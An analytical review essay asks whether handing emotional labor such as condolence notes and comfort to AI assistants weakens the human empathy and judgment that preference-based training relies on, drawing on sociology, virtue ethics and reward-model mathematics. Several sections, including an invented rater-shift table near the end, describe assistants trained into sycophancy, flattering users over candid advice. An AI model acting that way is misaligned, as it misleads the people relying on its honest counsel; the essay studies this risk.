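# Whether delegating emotional labor to AI assistants erodes the human capacities alignment relies on

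## The claim, its terms and the five steps it needs

Emotional labor is the work of managing one's feelings, and how one shows them, to produce a feeling in someone else. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term for paid work, but a wider sense includes unpaid care for family and friends. AI assistants now do some of this work when they draft condolences and apologies, comfort people who are upset, and advise them on their quarrels.

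AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and developers' main methods for it rely on human judgments about which outputs are better. If people who hand over emotional labor to AI assistants become less able or less willing to care for and judge one another, the judgments that AI systems learn from could get worse. No known study tests this whole claim, but it breaks down into five steps, each of which can be checked against evidence. Some terms need defining first.

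### One bereavement, four uses of an assistant

Suppose Tom's wife has died and his friend Ruth does not know what to write to him. She types two lines into an assistant and gets back a warm, fluent paragraph. If she sends it as her own, that is ghostwriting. Requests like hers are ordinary. *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (Associated Press, 2026) describes uses that include wedding vows, love letters and birthday tributes. In AARP's *I’m Writing a Friend’s Eulogy. Can I Use AI?*, a reader asks an etiquette columnist that question. The Prindle Institute (2023) calls such texts "emotional writing", meaning writing that certain emotions normally accompany.

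Ghostwriting comes in degrees. OpenAI's *Write an anniversary message*, a page of ready-made requests for ChatGPT, offers options for writing a complete message, comparing short versions in several tones, or polishing a draft. Ruth does much of the work if she supplies a memory of Tom's wife and rewrites half the paragraph, but almost none if she pastes it unread. In that case, she doesn't picture Tom reading it or cross out the line that would hurt him. Tom may lose something too. *Empathy as a predictive signal*, a short 2026 article, argues that people use another person's empathy to judge how close they are and how much commitment to expect later, and that empathy is less useful for this once it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced.

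Instead of supporting Tom herself, Ruth could also point him to a chatbot that will talk with him at three in the morning. This is substitution, in which the AI supports a third person in the user's place.

Or the grief may be partly Ruth's own. She knew Tom's wife, and she talks it over with the assistant instead of ringing her sister. This is AI support, and it is mainly her sister who misses out on practice at comforting. Ruth misses other things, which the psychologist Desmond Ong describes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He uses "emotional offloading" for the worry that someone who takes every problem to an agreeable AI never learns to handle problems alone and never hears the disagreement a friend would offer.

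AI coaching is the remaining use. Ruth writes the message herself and asks the assistant which parts might hurt, or she rehearses the phone call with the assistant playing Tom. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, built a platform where participants comfort a language model playing someone who has, for example, lost a job or had a death in the family. An AI coach then comments on their replies. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, also distinguish AI that supplies empathy from AI that develops it in people. They favor the second, though they allow that even coaching could leave people less practiced at spontaneous empathy. The distinction also has commercial backers. Munis (2026), in *The rise of ‘social offloading’*, quotes an executive who warns against letting AI dictate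 what to say to one's boss, and whose company sells a tool for rehearsing the conversation.

Delegation means having an AI system do emotional labor that a person would otherwise have done. It covers ghostwriting, substitution, and AI support where a person would otherwise have done the comforting. It excludes coaching, because the person still produces the care. Experiments on the effects of coaching are therefore not evidence about whether ghostwriting is harmful, or vice versa.

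### What a person could lose

Psychologists use "empathy" for several things. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, identify three components on which researchers broadly agree. Cognitive empathy is recognizing what someone else is feeling, as when Ruth works out that Tom is more frightened than sad. Emotional empathy, which other researchers call affective, is sharing the feeling, so that Ruth feels some of Tom's fear. Motivational empathy is wanting to protect or improve the other person's wellbeing, which leads Ruth to call Tom. A person can have one component without the others. If Ruth sends Tom a ghostwritten note, she may want to help him as much as ever but skip the work of understanding what he feels.

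She could also fall short in ability, motivation or both. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, treat ability as an upper limit on empathy, and motivation as a willingness to enter situations that call for it. To measure willingness, they have each participant choose 40 times between a deck marked FEEL and a deck marked DESCRIBE. Either choice brings up a photograph of a child refugee, but participants are asked about the child's inner experience if they choose FEEL and only about outward appearance if they choose DESCRIBE. Participants who are able to empathize can still choose DESCRIBE every time.

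*To empathize with a group or an individual?* sets out the motivated-empathy view, in which people decide whether to empathize by weighing the time, money, distress and mental effort involved against the rewards. An AI assistant that seems able to empathize in someone's place could lead that person to make less effort to do so, which is called empathy offloading. The person may still be as able to empathize as before. *Kindergarten teachers’ compassion fatigue* summarizes a related theory, in which empathy arises from ability and propensity together, so a lack of either can produce a deficit.

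Expressed skill is also separate from what a person feels. Ruth may feel deeply for Tom and still write that he needs to move on. Kumar and colleagues score people's written replies. They add marks for inviting the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding, and deduct marks for giving unrequested advice, dismissing feelings and turning the conversation to oneself.

These differences determine what an experiment can show. People might regain their willingness as soon as the assistant is gone, but they would have to relearn a lost ability. A person's wording might also become clumsier without any change in their judgment of other people.

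### How AI systems learn from human judgment

Nobody can write down exact rules for a good condolence message, or for good behavior in general. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for social scientists to join the field, describes the basic alternative, in which researchers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model on the answers, and optimize the AI system to do well according to that model.

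Human feedback is the most familiar form. An assistant produces two replies to a widower who cannot sleep, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second system, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. The reward model then scores the assistant's replies in place of the raters, even in conversations no rater saw, and developers adjust the assistant to score higher. The assistant therefore tends to produce whatever the raters consistently favored, whether their reasons were good or bad.

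*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that raters work under a policy specifying what to prefer, so they do not simply follow their own taste. It adds that developers have supplemented human feedback with other techniques, but that human feedback "remains the basis for getting human values into AI."

Value learning is the broader idea of inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. It doesn't require hired raters. An assistant that worked for Ruth for years could infer from what she keeps and deletes that she prefers soothing replies to frank ones. But Ruth changes over those years, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that existing techniques represent a person's preferences as one fixed scoring of outcomes. This leaves it unclear whether a system should serve her past, present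 or future preferences.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, come closest to stating the whole claim. They argue that relationships with AI systems shape both what people want and the perceptions behind their feedback, which makes alignment "a non-stationary target." Their argument is theoretical and mostly concerns attachment and influence. They discuss lost practice briefly, suggesting that company without friction could impair people's ability to handle compromise and conflict, and that some deliberate friction could keep their capacities from atrophying.

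### The capacities these methods draw on

A rater who compares two replies to a widower has to imagine how each would affect him. A line about his wife being in a better place may comfort one widower and enrage another. A rater who cannot imagine these reactions will judge the replies by length or polish instead.

People also bring their quarrels to assistants, usually with only one party in the conversation. To rate the assistant's answer well, a person has to judge the conflict fairly and give some weight to the absent party, such as a sister or colleague, because the user's gratitude is a poor guide to whether the answer was fair.

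Alignment also relies on people's tolerance for unwelcome truth. If users and raters give lower scores to replies that tell them they were wrong, training will reward sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than is warranted. Kirk and colleagues describe sycophancy as a by-product of training systems to maximize user approval.

The last capacity is knowing what one wants on reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes human values to be whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection." Its ideal is the answer a person would give with biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe what reflection has to sort through: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract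 values, which coexist and often conflict. At midnight Ruth wants relief, but she also wants to be a friend who turns up. A system that learned only from her midnight choices would misjudge what she wants, and she can correct it only if she can tell the two wants apart. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) raises the possibility that people who keep receiving ready-made goals from AI will lose practice in asking what to pursue.

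Emotional labor probably does not exercise all four capacities equally. Writing to Tom clearly requires noticing how words affect him. It is less closely connected to judging a stranger's quarrel, and even less to reflection.

How much a decline would matter also depends on the alignment method. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* considers debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a person picks the winner, and suggests that it may work only if judges are above some threshold of ability. This is an intuition, not a finding. If it is right, a modest decline would do little harm where judges are well above the threshold and a great deal where they are near it.

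### The five steps

For delegation to erode what alignment relies on, all of the following have to hold:

1. People delegate emotional labor in quantity.
2. Delegation reduces their practice at it, or their willingness to do it.
3. The loss persists without the AI and reaches judgment or preferences.
4. The people affected supply the feedback, or are the people whose values an AI system learns.
5. Training does not detect or correct the change.

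If each step has a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17 percent. Delegation could still be harmful if one step failed. If step 4 failed, for example, people might still become worse friends to one another, but AI systems would not learn from the decline.

Low use would count against step 1, and so would heavy use for emotional labor that people would not have done themselves. If Ruth would otherwise have signed a printed card or sent nothing, the assistant has displaced hardly any of her labor. Step 1 therefore depends on how much care people would have given others without an assistant.

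Step 2 would fail if people who delegate went on caring for others as much as before. Ruth, for example, might spend the half hour she saved at Tom's house. The step would also fail if people learned from the drafts. In CNA's *AI can be more comforting than a person* (2026), psychology researchers argue that careful use of AI could make people better at supporting one another. Landes and Everett find it plausible that empathy is a skill that declines when AI steps in too often, but they concede that nobody yet knows the long-term effects of using AI to train empathy.

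Step 3 requires either deskilling, which is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over, or a lasting fall in willingness to do it. One poor performance on a day when the assistant is missing is not enough. The loss must also spread beyond the delegated task, since a person may get worse at composing condolences and still recognize a good one. Quick recovery would count against this step, as would a loss confined to wording. Moral deskilling, in which people lose practiced moral perception and judgment because they have too few occasions to use them, would count for it.

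A person's preferences could change even if their skills stay intact. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes how patients who find an AI system's empathy as satisfying as a caregiver's might come to see empathy as a technical performance and to value human presence differently. AI advice might also change a person's judgment directly, without any loss of practice. Evidence of such influence is relevant to step 3 but does not support step 2.

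Step 4 depends on who the raters are. It would fail if developers chose raters who delegate little emotional labor, or if the rating policy decided the cases in which raters' judgment had declined. Systems that learn from their own users are more exposed to eroded judgment, since the heaviest users may supply the most feedback.

As for step 5, random errors by individual raters tend to cancel out in a large sample, but a preference shift, meaning a systematic change in what people choose or approve, does not. Raters who have all shifted the same way will still agree with one another. Developers might catch the shift by comparing new ratings with old ones, or with what later happened to the people who received the advice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives some ground for optimism, since it describes researchers developing better tools for reliable feedback.

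Correction, however, requires deciding what counts as an error. A generation that comes to regard AI-written condolences as perfectly good may have lost something, or may simply have changed its mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats such cases as a challenge that better information does not remove, because even a person's informed preferences can change through drift, choice or transformation. Holding AI systems to the older standard can also cause problems. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a system tied too strongly to historical preferences becomes more misaligned as its environment changes. One reasonable test is whether the people concerned would reject the change on reflection, but delegation may also erode their ability to reflect on what they want.

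## What sociology and philosophy predict about handing over emotional work

Step 2 of the claim assumes that people stay able and willing to care for others partly by doing it. Sociologists and philosophers were examining that idea long before AI assistants existed. Hochschild's account of emotional work gives one reason to welcome delegation and another to worry about it.

### Surface acting and deep acting

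*The Managed Heart* (Hochschild, 1983) draws on questionnaires from 261 university students and on research among flight attendants and bill collectors. At Delta Airlines' training center, Hochschild heard a pilot urge trainees to go out and really smile. Much of the book is about such paid performances, but Hochschild thinks they build on what she calls emotion work, which people already do in private.

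In both settings people follow feeling rules, which are shared expectations about what someone ought to feel and what feelings people owe one another. A mourner who feels relieved at a funeral may notice that relief doesn't suit the occasion and try to correct it. She is surface acting if she changes only what others can see, such as her voice or expression, and deep acting if she tries to change the feeling itself. Hochschild, following the Russian theater director Konstantin Stanislavski, thinks memory and imagination work better for this than ordering oneself to feel sad.

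One of the students had learned that a close friend had suffered a mental breakdown and was in a hospital hundreds of miles away. It bothered the student that he felt less upset than his roommate did, so he concentrated on his friend's state and began to picture him in the hospital. Hochschild suggests that he might then have recalled smaller breakdowns of his own and come to feel sorrow and empathy, moving from cognitive to emotional empathy.

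Writing to Tom could do the same for Ruth. To find the right words, she has to imagine his evenings in the house, and doing so may make her feel more for him. With a ghostwritten note, she can skip the imagining, so that feeling may never develop.

Deep acting isn't always good for people, though. Another student told Hochschild that she had talked herself into loving a man so that sleeping with him would seem right, and that keeping up the pretense felt like a secret breakdown.

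Hochschild worries mainly about estrangement, in which people stop experiencing their feelings as their own. One flight attendant could not shake off her cheerfulness after a long trip. Others threw themselves into the job until they felt nothing. Hochschild considers this numbness dangerous because people use their feelings to understand what events mean to them. Workers who clearly separated themselves from the role burned out less, but some of them felt like fakes or grew cynical. She argues that all of them would suffer less if they had more control over their working conditions.

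Estrangement in this sense hardly applies to Ruth, who has no employer telling her how to feel about Tom. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) describes a version that might, "affective self-alienation", in which an AI system gradually comes to shape a person's emotional responses, in place of her own history of deciding what matters. The person may not realize this is happening, because her altered feelings also determine what she notices. If it does happen, months of AI support are a more likely cause than an occasional ghostwritten note. It would also make step 5 harder, since people could not report a change they were unaware of. The paper's definition is not evidence of how often this harm occurs.

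### Relief from faking, or loss of feeling

Hochschild's distinction between surface and deep acting leads to opposite predictions about delegation. If Ruth would have forced out sympathetic phrases while thinking about something else, the assistant spares her surface acting. If she would have pictured Tom's situation until she felt for him, the assistant removes the deep acting.

*On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 494 correlations from 95 studies. Surface acting, and the clash between felt and required emotion, had correlations of .39 to .48 with signs of poor well-being, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that each statistically accounts for about 15 to 23 percent of the differences in well-being between workers. Deep acting had only a weak relationship with poor well-being.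 It was also linked to better emotional performance (.18) and more satisfied customers (.37), whereas surface acting was linked to slightly worse performance.

*Emotional labor and employee outcomes* (Humphrey, 2023) similarly concluded from 545 correlations in 175 studies that emotional labor can harm or benefit employees, depending on which kind of acting they use. However, a smaller analysis of 13 studies of tourism and hospitality in Turkey (Çeliker, Üstünel and Güzeller, 2019) found no significant relation between surface acting and burnout, a state of exhaustion and detachment from the people one serves. It did find slightly less exhaustion among workers who did more deep acting.

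Most of the relief from delegation should therefore come from giving up surface acting. Ruth would do best to delegate the messages she would have faked anyway, such as congratulations to a colleague she barely knows, and write to Tom herself. But she may be more tempted to delegate the note to Tom because it is harder to write. The meta-analyses don't show which she would choose, since they cover people who did the work themselves.

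They are also weak evidence of cause, as workers may fake more because they are already worn out. Smiling at passengers all day is also very different from writing two condolence notes a year. Teachers are at work too, but their situation is a little closer to that of friends and relatives, because they have more freedom than most service workers and know the same students for longer. *The relationships between teachers' emotional labor and their burnout and satisfaction*, a meta-analysis covering 33,248 teachers, found correlations generally in the expected direction.

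Ghostwriting may not even end the faking. If Tom thanks Ruth for her beautiful letter, she has to live up to it in person, which means surface acting again. Hochschild noticed something similar in her later work on people who buy personal services. In an afterword for the book's twentieth anniversary, she discusses an online advertisement in which a shy millionaire offers to pay a woman by the hour to host his parties, accompany him to events and massage him. She thinks he wants the results of emotional labor without doing any. She also expects he may have to work to stay as detached from his assistant as he thinks he can be.

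A California executive in the same afterword hired someone to help organize her daughter's birthday party. She saw the disappointment in her daughter's eyes and concluded that she had gone too far. Her reaction suggests that people may take the work back when they see that someone they love is hurt, which could be one limit on delegation. That limit is weaker when Ruth texts Tom, because she is much less likely to see his face.

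### Vallor's argument from practice

Hochschild's theory explains what a person skips on one occasion. The philosopher Shannon Vallor offers an argument about what happens after many. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots, and treats moral skills as prerequisites for practical wisdom and good character. Applied to emotional labor, the argument runs as follows:

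1. People acquire virtues such as compassion and patience by practicing the moral skills behind them.
2. They can practice only if situations arise that call for those skills.
3. Some technologies remove such situations, or deal with them in the person's place.
4. People who rely on these technologies will therefore develop less virtue, unless they find other occasions to practice.

The idea that virtue takes practice goes back to Aristotle. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains why many philosophers still accept it. On their account, a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for, does it, and has fitting feelings about it, and no set of rules fully captures that ability. Ruth can't look up whether Tom would like to hear a funny story about his wife. She has to know him and to have misjudged such things before.

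But acquiring a skill differs from keeping one. A fifty-year-old woman who has comforted friends since her teens might write no condolences for five years and still keep the skill, while a fifteen-year-old boy who delegates every apology might never learn to apologize. Vallor's argument doesn't establish how much practice an adult needs.

It is also unclear how much practice people get from the tasks they delegate. Ruth sees colleagues, neighbors and her own children every day, and each gives her chances to notice how someone feels, so losing the practice of writing the note to Tom may matter little by comparison. But a few hard occasions, such as deaths and serious quarrels, may teach people more than a hundred easy ones, and no one has measured whether they do.

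Whether technology takes away practice depends on what people do with their time. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) concludes from 937 papers that digital technology often does harm by displacing other activities rather than directly. That fits Vallor's argument, but it also means that using an assistant may weaken a skill in one person and not in another. The review bears only indirectly on emotional labor, because it covers thinking skills such as attention and memory, and only 21 of its 584 empirical papers deal with AI. It was also designed to collect harms.

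Vallor calls the effect of new technologies on moral skills ambiguous, and the word "upskilling" in her title allows for improvement. She is pessimistic because she thinks market and cultural forces don't currently favor the better outcomes. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research proposal from the Australian National University, assumes that automating a task usually weakens people's skill at it, but it also leaves open whether this is true of moral skill.

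Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. Hochschild's 2012 preface gives an example without AI. When a Boston hospital restructured its nursing, acts such as listening to a patient's story or patting an arm lost importance because they did not appear on the charts. The nurses still knew how to comfort people but had less time to do it. If AI assistants change care in that way, tests of individual empathy could show no decline even though people receive less empathy.

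The other objection starts from a remark by Wood and Rebera that judgment is a finite resource. If they are right, a person who delegates routine messages might have more judgment left for the cases that matter. But they write mainly about the military, where commanders can decide in advance which decisions a human should make. Ruth has no such system, so she would have to notice on her own that a message is not routine.

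### How caring forms the carer

Care ethics is a school of moral philosophy that starts from relationships of dependence and need rather than rules or consequences. One argument in this tradition is that giving care shapes the carer. Someone who looks after a sick father learns to notice when he is hiding pain. She also comes to want his comfort for its own sake, and she learns this through the dull parts of the job as much as the tender ones. Vallor discussed robots and caregiving in *Carebots and caregivers* (2011).

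This argument applies even if the technology improves. Suppose an assistant comforts Tom perfectly, and he is happier than he would have been with Ruth's clumsy letter. Ruth still misses whatever effect writing the letter would have had on her. Most studies of empathic AI measure how recipients or outside judges react, so they cannot detect this loss.

Caring for others can also harm the person who does it. Hochschild describes the altruist who attends so closely to others' needs that she loses track of her own, and thinks women run this risk more than men because families have traditionally expected them to do the caring. An exhausted daughter who lets a machine do some of the comforting may become kinder as a result. So the argument also has to assume that the care people delegate is mostly the kind that would have improved them, and its defenders have not shown this.

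### Will empathic AI replace kindness or add to it?

In *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, the psychologists Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025) predict how AI will affect both sides of a relationship, whereas Vallor and the care ethicists consider one person at a time. People hesitate to ask for empathy because asking is an imposition, and when they do ask, they often get unwanted advice. An AI assistant is always available and never impatient, so those who need comfort will turn to it. Those who would have given comfort will then gladly leave the job to the assistant, because empathizing is uncomfortable and takes effort.

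Suppose Ruth stops calling her sister because the assistant is easier to talk to at midnight. Her sister sees that Ruth seems fine and stops asking how she is. Neither has decided to care less, but a year later they may both find it awkward to start again.

*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts the harm in its title unless people use AI only to reinforce human empathy. The prediction rests on two assumptions. The first is that people will withdraw their empathy when they think an AI can provide it, which the experiments in *Go Cry to GPT* test directly. The second is that kindness depends so heavily on exchanging empathy that little of it would remain without that exchange. But Ruth could leave all the comforting words to an assistant and still drive Tom to his hospital appointments.

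*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, takes a more hopeful view. They point out that people tire of empathizing, avoid doing it for strangers, feel more for members of their own group, and will treat others unfairly to help someone they feel for. When the team prompted ChatGPT with tasks modeled on classic experiments, its replies showed none of these tendencies. They add that people can feel cared for by a chatbot even when they know it is only simulating care.

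Inzlicht and colleagues had thin evidence when they published in early 2024. It included their own informal trials of ChatGPT and a study in which health professionals preferred its answers to doctors' answers on an online forum. They acknowledge that the patients themselves did not judge the answers. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) notes that claims of superior AI empathy still come from experiments in which models respond to short emotional passages. Such passages leave out the shared history that a friend of twenty years would remember.

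The hopeful authors also concede much of the case against them. They compare outsourcing empathy to overusing satellite navigation, which might weaken people's ability to find their way around their own cities. They accept that outsourcing could make people less able to empathize and less likely to express empathy spontaneously. People who get used to tireless sympathy may come to think less of the limited kind that humans offer. An assistant that sympathizes with everything might even encourage someone to exploit the people close to them. But the authors also raise the possibility that people will use AI to correct their own biases and express empathy better, and they describe the long-term consequences as an open question.

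The two papers disagree partly because they focus on different people. Inzlicht and colleagues' argument is strongest for people with whom other humans fail to empathize, such as strangers, members of other groups and people whose friends are worn out. An assistant that comforts them replaces little human care, so people lose little practice in caring for others. Shastry and colleagues focus on close relationships, where a partner or friend would otherwise have provided the care. Which group accounts for more of the emotional use of AI is a question for step 1, and neither paper measures it.

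Human bias also complicates the link to alignment. If empathy leads people to favor whoever is in front of them, a rater who has lost some of it might judge a quarrel more fairly, because she would also consider the absent person's side. But she might also fail to see why a reply would hurt someone. None of these theories predicts which effect would be larger.

### Greeting cards, secretaries and hired mourners

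People have long delegated emotional labor to others by buying cards with printed verses, having secretaries draft their letters, paying carers to sit with their parents and hiring mourners for funerals. Societies that did so still produced people who could comfort a friend, which is some reason to expect that delegating it to AI will do no more harm.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. Anyone can see that a company wrote the verse in a card, so the sender often feels obliged to add a line. Hired mourners perform in public and don't stop the family from grieving. Having a secretary write the boss's condolences is much closer to ghostwriting, since the recipient may never find out, but few people ever had a secretary.

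The Los Angeles Times' *Outsourcing your life* (2012) reports on Hochschild's book *The Outsourced Self*, for which she interviewed more than 100 people. Services that only the rich once bought had spread to the middle classes, who were hiring people to choose their gifts, name their children and show affection to their parents. Some customers paid a "wantologist" to help them work out what they wanted. Hochschild's earlier afterword mentions an advertisement for an assistant who would handle personal correspondence, and a Japanese company that supplied someone to help end a romance. People could buy help with nearly all the emotional work in Ruth's bereavement before chatbots existed, though the price usually made them think twice.

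For the claim about alignment, the difference in price matters less than the difference in who gets the practice. When a family hired a nanny or a secretary, the person they hired did the emotional labor and got the practice. Hochschild traces chains of such transfers, in which a woman in Manila cares for a richer family's children while her eldest daughter looks after her own. These arrangements can be unjust, but a person does the caring at every link. When Ruth hands the letter to an AI assistant, nobody gets practice at comforting others. The number of people in a society who are good at it could then fall, and with it the number who could judge an AI system's attempts.

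Defenders of new technology often reply that new skills replace old ones. People might, for instance, become skilled at judging drafts instead of writing them. That would suit a rater's work, if a person can learn to judge condolences without ever having written any. Vallor's later paper *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* grants that automation has historically opened new fields for human expertise, but warns that present economic and political conditions may break the pattern.

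The history also lacks a baseline, which makes it less reassuring than it looks. Hochschild's interviews show how customers felt about the services they bought, but not whether those customers became worse at caring than similar people who bought nothing. If greeting cards did make people slightly less articulate about grief, probably nobody would have noticed.

### The case of younger users

If practice matters most while people are still learning, adolescents should be at greatest risk. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026) argue this in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*. It is a position paper with no data of its own, though its title reads like a finding. Its only graph of results comes from an earlier study of 666 people, which found a correlation of −.68 between AI use and critical thinking scores. That study didn't measure empathy or emotional control, and a correlation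 cannot show whether using AI weakened people's thinking or weaker thinkers used more AI.

The argument has some force. Jiao and colleagues imagine a socially anxious teenager who tells an assistant that everyone dislikes them. One reply sympathizes, and another gently asks what the evidence is. They argue that adult raters will train the assistant to sympathize, because raters prefer that reply and never see whether the teenager has learned to cope six months later. The teenager would then miss the manageable stress that teaches young people to calm themselves, question their first reactions and put up with conflict. The paper supports this with theories of learning and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial automation, but it includes no observations of teenagers losing these skills.

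As a remedy, they propose training assistants with a penalty subtracted from the reward when the emotional tone of a reply resembles the user's too closely. A formula scores the resemblance, with 1 as a perfect match. The penalty is zero up to a score of 0.3, and above that it is a tenth of the excess, so a score of 0.8 would reduce the reward by 0.05. This measure is crude, because a sad reply to a bereaved child could incur the same penalty as one that feeds a teenager's panic. They warn that an emotionally neutral system might respond coldly to someone in real distress, and they would add safety overrides for crises. They also outline tests with experts, simulated users and finally adolescents, but they have not carried them out.

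Jiao and colleagues think adults are largely safe, since an adult who seeks comfort from an AI has already learned to manage feelings alone. If so, the raters who train today's systems should keep their judgment however much they delegate, and the claim about alignment would apply to their successors. Testing that claim would mean following teenagers who use these assistants heavily until they are old enough to be raters.

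## How a change in people's judgment would reach a trained AI system

If delegation made some people worse at judging caring replies, or less inclined to value them, whether AI systems changed as a result would depend on how training turns people's judgments into behavior, which steps 4 and 5 cover. Part of the answer can be calculated because the training methods have a mathematical form.

### From comparisons to scores

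Ruth snaps at her sister on the phone, then asks an assistant whether she was in the wrong. Reply A says kindly that she probably was and suggests an apology. Reply B says her sister is oversensitive. A developer shows both replies to many raters, and each rater picks one.

To build a reward model from such choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every reply has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

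P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a gap of 0.85 gives 70 percent, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90 percent. Adding 10 to every score leaves these chances the same, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device."

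The reward model that produces these scores is usually a neural network. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard way to fit it. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), where r is the network's score for a reply. The penalty is close to zero when the chosen reply scores far above the rejected one and large when it scores far below. Developers adjust the network to minimize the total penalty. If A wins 70 percent of its comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. The network scores new replies by features that chosen replies tend to share, such as warmth or agreement.

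When raters disagree, this procedure works like an election. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, it ranks replies by their Borda score, meaning how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This favors replies that nobody strongly dislikes over replies that some people love and others hate. Candid replies about a family quarrel may well divide people, so they could rank lower even when the raters are excellent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The training target would therefore already be a compromise before any erosion of people's judgment.

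### Random error and preference shift

Suppose, as an invented example, that able raters prefer the candid reply A to the flattering reply B 70 percent of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.85. If 40 percent of raters become too tired to read the replies and choose at random, they pick A half the time, so A wins 62 percent of comparisons overall (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50). The gap shrinks to 0.49, but A would keep the higher score unless every rater chose at random.

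Suppose instead that a share q of the raters have come to like being agreed with and so prefer A only 20 percent of the time. A then wins 0.7 − 0.5q of the comparisons. Once q passes 0.4, A loses more often than it wins, and the flattering reply gets the higher score.

Collecting more data doesn't help. If half the raters have shifted, A's true win rate is 45 percent. A sample of 100 comparisons would usually land within 10 points of that figure and a sample of 10,000 within one point, so the larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

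Tests with artificial errors support the first half of this argument. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 simulated labels. The trend seen with clean labels persisted, though the researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons to emerge clearly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that randomly corrupting a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, only from 84.3 to 80.4 percent.

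Random error can still harm the trained system. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes simulated raters who become twice as noisy and so behave as if every difference in quality were half as large. Their accuracy on a pair they used to label correctly 90 percent of the time falls to 75 percent. In a small simulated world, a slight increase in noise did not harm the trained system, but doubling the noise did.

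*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) provides evidence on shared errors from simulated judges with systematically different preferences. Methods that pooled all the judges settled on biased scores as the samples grew. When the researchers added many biased judgments to a set of their own data, every method they tried reversed the ranking.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to distress among raters. They hypothesize that people who label disturbing material under pressure come to favor replies that offer instant, unconditional validation. If a fifth of the labels come from people in that state, and their preference for such replies is 15 points higher as a result, the overall preference rises by 3 points. Raters who share an employer and a workload may also make the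 same errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. These numbers are assumptions, as nobody has measured the effect in real raters.

Their proposed check would also work for delegation. If distress is the cause, preferences should drift on prompts about grief, loneliness or crisis but not on neutral ones. Delegation might affect ratings in a similar way, so that people judge recipes as they did before but increasingly prefer flattery in advice about a sister.

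Random error can be reduced by collecting more comparisons, having several raters judge each pair, and using training methods that tolerate noise. None of these corrects a shift in the raters' preferences, which can be detected only by checking current ratings against something else, such as older comparisons. Developers commonly test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, but if the same raters supplied those comparisons, the test would miss the shift because the model would predict the shifted preferences well.

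### How optimization enlarges a small bias

When developers train the assistant on these scores, they add a penalty for departing from its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, training multiplies the assistant's original odds of giving A rather than B by e^(β × gap), where β is the weight the developer gives the scores relative to the penalty. The table continues the invented example, with β set to 10 and an assistant that at first gives both replies equally often.

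| Raters | A wins | Reward gap | Trained assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All able | 70% | 0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 40% choose at random | 62% | 0.49 | 99% |
| 30% have shifted | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 50% have shifted | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 60% have shifted | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

When the raters' support for candor falls from 55 to 45 percent, the assistant goes from mostly candid to mostly flattering. Real training only approximates this formula, and real assistants choose among far more than two replies. But the example shows why a modest change in a population's judgment could matter a lot near the tipping point and very little elsewhere.

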